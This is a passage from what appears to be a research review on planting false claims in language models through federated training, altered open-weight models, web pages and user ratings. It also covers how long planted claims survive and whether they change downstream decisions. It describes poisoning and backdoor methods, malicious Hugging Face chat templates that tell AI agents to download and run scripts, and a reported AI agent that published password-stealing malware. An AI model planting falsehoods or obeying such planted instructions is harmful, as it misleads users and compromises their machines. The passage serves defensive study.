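The calculations are much less reassuring for a consortium, where one hacked or disloyal bank among ten already has a tenth of the weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that a consortium's coordinator includes every member in every round, so random selection offers no protection. Their argument relies instead on the difficulty of turning a member dishonest.

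Banks and hospitals employ professionals to maintain their software and have binding contracts with one another. Unless a member chose to cheat, an attacker would have to break into a large organisation and stay there throughout training, changing one update after another. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast this with large, publicised password thefts, in which the thieves take information without altering the victim's systems. They think a plausible attack on a consortium would require a strong incentive, such as money, and either several members willing to break their contracts together or one willing to hack the others and risk prosecution.

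Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a dishonest member so unlikely that they did not test what one could do by altering its updates. Their experiment on consortia simulated 50 organisations, each training on data from many customers, and had some customers supply false data, up to 100 times the normal amount each. The attack had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the dishonest customers were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. This is useful evidence that a bank's customers cannot easily spoil a shared model, but the paper offers only an argument about how much damage the bank itself could do.

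The argument has some force, since a bank has a known address, a regulator and a reputation to lose. But a contract deters only a member that expects to be caught, and the other members would find it hard to prove that a false update was deliberate. Contracts don't deter an outside hacker, and they do little to deter an employee with a grudge. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves recommend federated learning as a way for parties that don't trust one another, such as competing banks, to train a model together.

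Their point about staying inside the victim's systems also depends on how long training takes. Their models needed at least 500 rounds, while the ShadeEdit attack took 20. An intruder with access for the length of a short fine-tuning project might have enough time.

Adding members to a consortium makes attacks more likely but each one easier to withstand. If each member had a 1% chance of being compromised during training, and the chances were independent, at least one would be compromised about 10% of the time in a consortium of ten and 63% of the time in a consortium of a hundred. But one dishonest member among a hundred would have only 1% of the weight, and after 20 rounds, even without resistance, it would have moved the shared model only 18% of the way to its target. The 1% chance of compromise is only an illustration, since nobody has published a rate for real consortia.

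Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning could do serious damage, despite the cap on updates, once about 10% of participants were dishonest. They consider that share unrealistic for phones, and they are probably right, but a consortium of ten would reach it with one dishonest member.

### Sabotage and a single false claim

All these experiments measured general sabotage, in which the attacker lowers a model's accuracy on everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose it partly because a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time, and partly because it is harder than a targeted attack. They note that mislabelling some training data can plant a backdoor in a federation that uses the best available defences, while general sabotage by the same method has no effect even on an unprotected one. In one experiment they cite, by Bhagoji and colleagues, a single attacker made a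 model misclassify one chosen example every time under plain averaging. In another, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word, and it worked more than 90% of the time.

A planted claim is more like these targeted attacks. It changes the model's answers on only one subject, so the honest updates have less to correct. So the finding that a few participants can't ruin a model is weak evidence that they can't plant a false claim in it.

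Later experiments on language models make consortia look more vulnerable than Shejwalkar and colleagues supposed. Assuming the ten participants in the ShadeEdit simulation had equal amounts of data, false examples made up only about 1% of the total in the mildest attack, yet the model produced the false claim 64% of the time under plain averaging. When they made up about 4%, it produced the claim every time. The rise in factual errors that Dong and colleagues reported suggests that general sabotage can work on language models too.

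These results do not refute the argument about phones. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a fifth of the participants, 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning in a mass-device federation. Neither group tested a chosen falsehood in a large language model with one dishonest participant in a thousand. The sceptics have the stronger case for federations like Gboard's, at least where the coordinator caps the size of updates. They have also shown that a consortium of ten is difficult for an attacker to join, but the evidence is against them once an attacker is inside.

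### Cheaper ways to plant a falsehood

Someone who wants a language model to spread a lie does not have to join a federation. PoisonGPT showed that a stranger could alter an open-weight model and upload it under a misleading name, and doing so has become cheap. In July 2026, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that a security researcher had poisoned such a model in about an hour for under $100. The researcher was Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate for the software company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

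Paxton-Fear described the work in posts on X, and Antipov (2026) gave a fuller account on the Russian site SecurityLab, in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"). Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a different style, and found that it kept to the new style even when told to go back to the old one. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a security hole that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. It did this for new requests and in subject areas that the examples had not covered. Larger models were easier to corrupt than small ones.

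The demonstration produced insecure code and no false facts, and Antipov gives no success rate to compare with those from the federated experiments. Paxton-Fear had sole control of the model, which is the advantage of this route. But the $100 cost doesn't include persuading anyone to use the model, which may be the hardest part when it comes from an unknown source.

Antipov describes a related attack demonstrated by David Kaplan, of the company Origin, whose model secretly emailed data to an outsider while working on drug development. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warned in November, in *Trained to betray*, that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents (programs that write and run code for a user) carry out an attacker's commands. Both attacks need a model that can act through other software, but a false claim can do harm if someone just reads it.

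False web pages are another option, because developers train language models on text from the web. One person could write the 250 documents used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But someone who publishes a page can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that it will pass the developer's filters, and may have to wait months for the next model. A claim that contradicts thousands of accurate pages might also need many more than 250 documents. The experiment doesn't show how many, because it measured whether a trigger made models produce gibberish.

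Hillel and colleagues studied a third route, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies use to train later versions of a chatbot. An ordinary user can't write the chatbot's answers, but can ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approve the answer whenever it chooses the false one. Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant false financial news, including a claim about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

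Hillel and colleagues also measured how much this kind of training could change a model's knowledge if an attacker could write the training examples directly. The model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones, while its score on a short general-knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. These figures are an upper limit for an attacker with inside access, not a measure of what an ordinary user achieved. Many of the planted facts were about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag", so the training did not have to overwrite correct knowledge.

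It is unclear whether the method would work on a popular chatbot, where one person would supply far less than a tenth of the ratings. Hillel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' result as a reason to think the number of bad examples matters more than their proportion, but they did not test this with ratings. They also tried their request on GPT-5, a much stronger model than the two they trained, and it too produced the false statement about as often as intended. They could not train GPT-5 on the results.

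The four routes differ mainly in what the attacker must already have and in who hears the claim.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who would hear the claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model | A copy of an open-weight model and perhaps $100 | People who download the model or use a product built on it | Getting anyone to choose a stranger's model |
| False web pages | A few hundred pages, possibly many more | Users of any model trained on those pages | Developers may miss the pages or filter them out |
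| Ratings of answers | An ordinary user's account | Users of that chatbot's next version | Ratings from everyone else |
| Federation | Control of at least one participant | All the members, and the people they serve | Getting in, and then getting past the aggregation rule |

For an outsider with no special access, the first three clearly require fewer resources. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly observed that someone who controls a huge network of hijacked phones could find a better use for it. An intruder in a bank's computers could steal money or customer records, and might decide that planting a false statement in a language model isn't worth the risk.

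### What attackers have done so far

Most recorded real attacks on shared models involve ordinary malware. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face had known of malicious models on its site since at least 2024. The security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models there and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 of them. Another company, JFrog, had found more than 100 models that could run any code their makers chose on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

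In November 2026, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, the work of two attackers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times in total, though there may be fewer victims because one person can download a model more than once. Five is far below Protect AI's 51,700, largely because Protect AI counted anything suspicious, while Düzgün looked for particular tricks in GGUF, a common file format for running models on one's own computer, and counted only clearly malicious models.

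One attacker, known as Mir2k, hid a program for taking control of Windows computers at the end of two model files, where the software that runs the model never reads. Some days later, the attacker changed the files' chat templates, the short scripts that arrange a conversation before the model reads it, so that the model would begin each answer with a command for the user to run. That command would unpack the hidden program. When a certain phrase appeared, the other attacker's templates added an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

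Two days before the scan, JFrog had found another malicious account, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had published a fake version of a small Llama model whose files contained a password-stealing program. The program ran first on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

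In each of these cases, the attacker wanted to run code on someone's computer, and none involved a planted false fact. The closest example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Semgrep, which employs Paxton-Fear, wants the industry to audit models much more thoroughly, so it had good reason to mention a real case if it knew of one.

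This supports the sceptics only partly, because the scans could not have found a planted fact. Düzgün's tool inspects the chat template and looks for extra data in the file. It can also rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any falsehood stored in them would remain. Semgrep says that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in a model's parameters.

The attackers' preference for malware is better evidence. Stolen passwords are worth money immediately, whoever the victim is, whereas a false fact makes money only if someone believes it and then acts in a way that benefits the attacker, such as by buying a particular share. The people now attacking Hugging Face therefore have little reason to switch to planting false facts, even if these would be harder to detect than malware.

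### What a federation offers an attacker

The comparison of costs leaves out what the attacker gains. A hospital's technical staff would be unlikely to install a model from an unknown Hugging Face account, and many hospitals would forbid it, but the staff would install a model that their own hospital had helped to train. An attacker inside the federation can therefore reach people whom the cheaper routes mostly miss, and who have more reason than most to believe the model's answers.

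The usual precautions against altered models would not help these users. Checking a model's origin would have caught the fake "EleuterAI" account, but a poisoned federated model would pass the same check because it does come from the consortium.

A federation also lets the attacker choose an audience. The 2,428 downloads of Düzgün's five models could have come from anyone. A model trained by ten hospitals goes to doctors and their patients, and one trained by ten banks goes to people who decide on loans. A false claim about one drug or one borrower might be more useful to an attacker if it reached a few hundred of these users than if it reached a million members of the public.

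Some potential attackers are already inside a bank. An outsider has to weigh the cost of breaking in against $100 for an altered model, but an employee who prepares the bank's training data already has access. So does an intruder who broke in for another purpose and finds the federation's software on the same network. Both could do other things with that access, such as changing the bank's own records, and most would probably prefer to. But changing those records affects only one bank, while a change to the shared model could reach the other nine without anyone breaking into them.

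## Whether a false claim survives later training

Planted claims usually weaken under later training, even when that training is about something else, but at very different rates. Organisations often continue training a model after an attack has ended, so even if one dishonest bank in ten can plant a false claim, honest training may remove it before it does much harm. A model that reaches its users soon after the attack will still contain the claim.

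### After the attackers leave

Zhang and colleagues tested this once, with two planted statements. The dishonest participants attacked for 20 rounds and then left, and honest participants trained the model for another 40. The success rate of the apple-seed claim fell by more than 80%, so by the end the model gave the false answer to fewer than one in five test questions. The racist stereotype mostly persisted.

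They suggest that the stereotype is harder to remove with ordinary fine-tuning because it fits better with what the model had already learned. They take this idea from other researchers' work on bias and did not test it, but some of their figures fit it. Models from clean federations gave the stereotyped answer to 2 to 6% of the test questions, but never gave the apple-seed answer. The stereotype was also easier to plant. With 5% false examples and plain averaging, planting it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the apple-seed claim.

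Other explanations fit the result equally well. For example, the original model may have avoided the stereotype because its developer had trained it to. The attack could have undone that training, and training on financial data would not restore it. A test of one false claim and one stereotype can't show which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence about how long false claims last in general.

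This test is more informative about how a claim can fade. If each round still had five participants, they went through about 128,000 training examples after the attack, all of them financial and presumably none about apple seeds. The simplified calculation of an attacker's share assumed that participants with no data on a subject would not change the relevant parameters. Here, such participants seem to have erased most of the claim without contradicting it.

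### Why unrelated training erases planted facts

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) took 50 facts that GPT-2 XL consistently got right, replaced them with false ones, and then trained the model on web text, unrelated facts, film reviews or general questions with answers. So that the new data couldn't contradict the edits, they removed every text containing a significant word from the edited statement or its true answer.

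The planted facts generally faded during later training, while the model's recall of facts from its original training hardly changed. It gave the right answer for about 80% of a separate set of original facts both before and after. Fading isn't inevitable, though, since facts planted with one editing method lasted nearly as well as the original ones on three of the four kinds of data.

In one example, Wen and Zhang made the model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The edit raised the probability of "Apple" to 99%. It fell to 30% after less than half a pass through the web text, and after two passes the most likely answer was Intel, at 25%. Microsoft, the correct answer, never returned to the top three. As in this example, the model usually moved to a related wrong answer and seldom returned to the correct one. A falling attack success rate can therefore look like a recovery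 even when the user still gets a wrong answer.

The model also gave planted answers a probability above 99% just after the edit, compared with about 60% for facts from its original training. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last because the model learned them from many differently worded texts and stores them across many layers, whereas an edit usually changes a few layers and relies on a single wording. If they are right, a success rate of 100% at the end of an attack is a poor guide to how long the claim will last.

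*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. The table gives the results for 100 planted facts, before and after training a LoRA adapter on common-sense questions. AlphaEdit is a newer editing method than MEMIT, designed to leave a model's other knowledge unchanged.

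| Model | MEMIT, before | MEMIT, after | AlphaEdit, before | AlphaEdit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99% | 89% | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-2 XL | 80% | 58% | 97% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 86% | 76% | 93% | 58% |

Every figure fell, but more than half of the successfully planted facts remained. This is worrying for anyone who relies on later training to remove false facts from a model. The size of the decline also depends on how strict the test is, because a model may stop stating a false claim but still rate it above the original. With 10,000 facts planted in GPT-J by MEMIT, success fell by 30 percentage points when the model had to write the planted answer. It fell by less than 5 points on a different set of facts, where the model only had to rate the planted answer above the original one.

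Cheng and colleagues also examined individual cases by hand. The planted answers that survived tended to be common words, such as "English" or "piano", while rare ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear. Specialist falsehoods might therefore fade sooner, though this rests on a few examples. Word frequency doesn't explain why the apple-seed claim and the stereotype differed in how well they survived, because "cancer" and "crime" are both common words.

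The two studies differ on which later training weakens planted facts. In GPT-2 XL, Wen and Zhang found that planted facts lasted as well as original ones when they trained only the last few layers, far from the edit. In Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers without edits cut success from 96% to 72%, but it was 98% after they trained all the layers. So a federation can't yet use the position of its adapters in the model to predict whether training them will weaken a planted claim.

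### How firmly a model can hold a falsehood

These edits were all brief and narrow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried a slower method that imitates how a model learns ordinary facts. For each of 24 false claims, they described a world in which the claim was true and had another language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the mixture, one claim at a time. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with asserting the claim in the model's instructions.

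The researchers tested in three ways whether a model would treat a planted claim like a fact it had learned normally. In one set of tests, the model had to do work in which the claim mattered but wasn't the subject. For example, a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write software for an oven. Another model had learned an invented theory that traders unconsciously prefer prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked it to repair a failing trading program, it built the theory into its plan and cited the fictitious economist behind it.

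In a second set of tests, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Claims from the synthetic documents mostly survived, whereas those given in instructions often did not, and AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Longer reasoning didn't help the model reject the claims either. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before answering, the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

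For the third set, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal values. The results of all three sets depended heavily on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held under pressure; the probe missed every one |
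| Earlier event, wrongly reported | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Held under pressure; the probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under pressure, but the probe could detect it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and the probe could detect it |

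The effect could be partial. In the case of the gravity claim, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most of the scores. This supports the idea that a claim the model already half accepts is easier to plant, but it only indirectly supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how long a claim lasts.

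*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on such documents might be playing a role, or might accept the claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out role-play by instructing an ordinary model to pretend that the claims were true. When asked to examine its own reasoning, that model gave up the claims much more readily than the trained models did. A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), also found that models abandon claims from their instructions much more readily under argument than claims they were trained on. It used 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

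Neither result shows how long a claim would last in a federation. A claim that withstands debate could still fade after honest updates because, unlike debate, they change the model's parameters. A claim learned from thousands of varied documents would probably last longer than one inserted by a quick edit, for the reason Wen and Zhang give, but this needs a direct test.

Using an adapter probably doesn't prevent an attacker from planting a claim this firmly. Slocum and colleagues used adapters throughout, and even the smallest possible one worked when they trained it for ten passes over the documents instead of one. The two studies differ more in the amount of text. Slocum and colleagues' false claims generally took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while the attackers in the ShadeEdit simulation planted each claim with just 20 rewordings of one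 question. Slocum and colleagues found that rewordings were about as good as varied documents at changing the answer to a direct question, but much worse at changing the model's reasoning about related matters. The apple-seed claim was therefore probably of the shallow kind, easy to bring out with a direct question and fairly easy to lose.

An attacker who prepared thousands of documents might do better, but the honest participants' training would still dilute the documents' effect. Slocum and colleagues controlled all the training and used equal amounts of ordinary and false text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents, or adding more unrelated text, affects how strongly a model holds the false fact. In a federation of ten with one dishonest member, the other nine would supply a great deal of unrelated text.

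### What users do to the model

Many organisations alter a shared model before they use it, and some train it on their own records. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, this kind of training removed most of the dishonest coordinator's advertising. The advertising declined slowly at first and then steeply.

| Training steps on the user's own data | Questions and answers used | Answers with the advertisement |
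|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 50 | 85% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 40 | 200 | 42% |
| 60 | 300 | 15% |
| 100 | 500 | 8% |

A clinic with only 100 examples would therefore have removed very little of the advertising. Zhu and colleagues think the advertising declined because its trigger was an ordinary request instead of a rare word, so normal medical training gradually weakened the link between them. If so, a falsehood about an obscure company would fade more slowly when a bank trained the model on its own data, since few of the bank's examples would relate to it. These figures come from one set of medical questions and one planted behaviour, so 500 examples might not be enough in other cases.

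Other users compress the model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper machines. This seems unlikely to remove a firmly planted false claim, because it seems to leave most ordinary knowledge intact. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.2% on a broad exam before compression and 50.3 to 51.6% after three methods that store parameters in four bits. This evidence is indirect, however, since the exam contained no planted facts, and rounding the parameters might remove a false claim that the model only slightly favours over the true answer.

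Users can also merge two or more models by combining their parameters, often to get the skills of each. Averaging a poisoned model equally with a clean one would halve the planted change, much as honest updates dilute it in a federation. The false answer would survive if half the change were still enough to make it more likely than the true one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which backdoors with triggers still had high success rates after merging. But the attackers designed those backdoors for merging, so the results are little evidence of whether a plain false claim that wasn't designed for it would survive.

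### Why the release date matters

The ShadeEdit test followed 20 rounds of attack with 40 honest rounds. A consortium that had planned 20 rounds would have no reason to run 60 unless it suspected a problem. It would release the model after round 20, when the apple-seed claim was strongest, and the later decline would never happen in the copies users received.

A few extra honest rounds might not help much. If the claim's success rate fell by the same proportion in each honest round, from 100% to 20% over the 40 rounds, it would still be 82% after five rounds, 67% after ten and 45% after 20. The real decline may have been faster at the start, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that a claim can still reach most of the people who ask about it while its success rate is falling.

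Randomly selecting participants offers little protection at the end of training. In the ShadeEdit simulation, the chance that neither dishonest participant takes part in any of the last three rounds is about 1%. With one dishonest participant, it would be 12.5%. If every member of a consortium joins every round, a dishonest member that stays to the end also takes part in the last update.

A dishonest coordinator has even more control over the timing. Zhu and colleagues placed their attack just before release because, like the sceptics, they expected honest updates to weaken anything planted earlier.

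Further training after release improves only the next version. If a hospital runs the model on its own machines, the false claim stays there until someone replaces or retrains that copy. How much this matters depends on the claim. A lie about a company's debts might need to last only a few days to affect a loan or a share price, whereas bad advice about a drug could do harm for as long as the hospital kept using the model.

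### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by planting at least 100 false claims through a simulated federation. The claims should cover all four kinds that Slocum and colleagues used, and should include some that the honest participants' data contradict and others that the data never mention. With 100 claims, a measured survival rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. They should also plant some true but unfamiliar facts in the same way, to test whether a claim fades because it is false or just because it is new.

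The researchers would need to repeat the attack on models of several sizes, from 3 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and with different random selections of participants. Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in small ones, but their experiments included no honest participants. In each run, the researchers would save copies of the model at the end of the attack and after 5, 10, 20 and 40 honest rounds, to represent different release dates.

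The researchers would then do to each copy what users ordinarily do: run it unchanged, compress it, merge it with a clean model, or train it on 100, 500 or 5,000 examples of their own. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), which combines knowledge editing with compression, has suitable measures of whether the edited answer appears, whether it carries over to related questions, and whether unrelated facts stay intact. The researchers should also count how often the true answer comes back, since Wen and Zhang found that it seldom does.

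If most false claims disappeared within five honest rounds or after fine-tuning on 100 of a user's own examples, the danger would largely be limited to people who use a fresh release unchanged, and a short delay before release would remove much of it. If claims that nobody's data contradicted survived 40 rounds and ordinary fine-tuning, a consortium could not rely on later training to remove them and would have to find them itself.

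## Whether a false answer leads to a wrong decision

A false claim can survive until a model's release and still do no harm, if nobody decides anything differently because of it. Most experiments on planted claims stop once the model repeats the claim. ShadeEdit's 99.5% success rate, for example, counts answers about apple seeds that nobody acted on. In October 2026 Tian and Rizoiu went further and traced planted falsehoods into choices that a program made from a model's answers and briefings that a model wrote for the public. Other researchers have measured how often people go along with wrong answers from AI systems. Tian and Rizoiu trained their models centrally, and the experiments with people didn't use a federation either.

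### A game that depends on capital cities

Their game, Guess the Capital, uses a board of eight city cards. For France, one card shows Paris, another shows the planted false capital, such as Berlin, and six show other capitals. A simple program with no knowledge of geography has to pick the capital of France using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The model is never given the whole board, and the questions don't indicate that a decision depends on its answers.

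Each card has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program compares the model's seven answers with the eight patterns and picks the card with the closest match. This rule is fixed, so the pick can change only if the model's answers change. A single wrong answer can't change the pick. Berlin beats Paris only if the model answers as if Berlin were the capital in at least three of the four questions that separate them, or in two if the tie-break favors Berlin.

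Any further training can make a model worse at answering such questions, so comparing a falsely trained model with the original would overstate the effect of the false facts. For each model trained on false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained another copy on the same material in the same order, with the true capitals in place of the false ones. In a related test, a Llama model trained on true capitals named all 12 correctly, but when it had to choose between two options, it repeated a passage of its training text on all 768 attempts. Without the matched copy, a similar failure in the falsely trained model would have seemed to be caused by the false capitals.

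The table sets the program's picks beside the direct tests described earlier, for all eight models at 1,000 false statements per fact.

| Model | Direct tests won by the false capital | False capital picked, true training | False capital picked, false training | Correct picks, true training | Correct picks, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
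| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models favored the false capital in nearly every direct test, but the rate at which the program picked it rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. As an estimate of the share of decisions the attacker would win, the direct result is about seven times too high for the smallest Qwen model and nearly 60 times too high for Llama-3.1-8B.

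The game's error correction explains only part of this. After false training, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital's side 42.4% of the time on single questions that separated the two cities, compared with 27 to 29% after true training. So a model that had fully learned the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" often failed to apply it to a question in another form. The false training used five sentence templates. An attacker who wrote thousands of varied documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, might change more of the decisions.

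A model may also be more likely to draw wrong conclusions from a false fact when it writes out its steps. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. One model, trained to give Berlin as Chile's capital, answered "Chilean peso" when it had to reply immediately. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 questions to three models of this size, the answer matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it replied immediately. Only four of the questions passed all the researchers' checks, so this is a hint at most. If the effect is real, it could matter for many current models, because they reason in writing before they answer.

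In other respects the experiment favored the attacker. In the runs with the two smallest models, false sentences made up about 35% of the training text, far more than one of ten banks could contribute.

### Correct answers that hide a change

A model can also pass the direct test and still lead the program to a wrong choice. With 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest Qwen models each kept the true capital ahead of the false one in 15 of 33 cases, so a tester would have cleared those facts. But those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's pick moved from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 such boards with the next size up. Two truthfully trained copies differed from each other in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the next size up.

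The direct test misses this because it records only which capital the model rates as more probable. For the facts that passed in the smallest model, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before the false training, and only about 1.2 times as probable afterward. The counts are small and come from very small models, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

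Training on the false claim also caused mistakes with no obvious link to it. Gemma-2-9B's correct picks fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The rest of the loss went to other cities. If some of the model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest overall match can be a third city. An investigator reviewing a series of these errors would not find the same falsehood repeated in them.

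Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on the true capitals. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After the repair, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but the program picked correctly on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A copy originally trained on true statements and given the same repair scored 88.4%. In the other version, the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, and the repaired model still scored 82.7%. A federation whose honest members have data on the subject looks more like this milder case, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

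Training on geography texts that left out the affected countries didn't help. Afterward, the model completed 146 of 165 prompts with the false city, up from 121. Wen and Zhang, by contrast, saw quick edits fade. The results may differ because these models had learned the false capitals from so many repetitions.

### A story that outlived its number

Real misinformation is rarely as simple as naming the wrong capital city. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported taking legal action against 183 people for fire offences of all kinds, and some of those people received only a caution. They had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting bushfires.

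Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. There were 100 passages, and the false ones made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained three copies of each kind and gave each copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson.

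Of the 36 answers given after training on the false posts, 15 stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine. No briefing from the other models contained it. Among the three copies trained on the false posts, the number of answers with the claim was 5, 2 and 8 out of 12.

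Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. To find out which part of the posts led to the false claim, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the claim in 8 of 12 answers when they gave the figure 183 and in 7 of 12 when they gave the true figure, 24, so a false story can spread from text in which every number is correct. Passages that mentioned charges never led to the claim, whichever number they used.

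When models repeated the false number less often, decisions based on their answers didn't improve either. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged, then checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. As training on the false posts went on, replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the replies that had given 183 early on now gave 133, which also exceeds both thresholds. The false posts explain only part of the errors, since models trained on neutral text ended with 68 wrong results and those trained on corrected posts with 48. None of the models gave the right figure at the end.

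When the researchers included in the request the correct distinction between charges and other legal action, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers they tested. A service that supplies reliable documents with each question might suppress a planted story in the same way, at least on subjects the documents cover.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

A briefing does harm only if its readers believe it and act on it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people doubt an AI system's answer, check it and rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies, and few studies examined real advice services run by companies, hospitals or governments.

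In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the others could consult ChatGPT. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, and followed its answer in 79.8% of those cases. They therefore gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong.

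Much of that 42% was not extra harm, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer without the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access to the faulty chatbot got 31.5%. The difference of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the wrong advice's effect. When the chatbot was right, participants scored 71.0%. Averaged over good and bad advice, people with the chatbot did slightly better than people without it, so they had some reason to keep using it. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65%.

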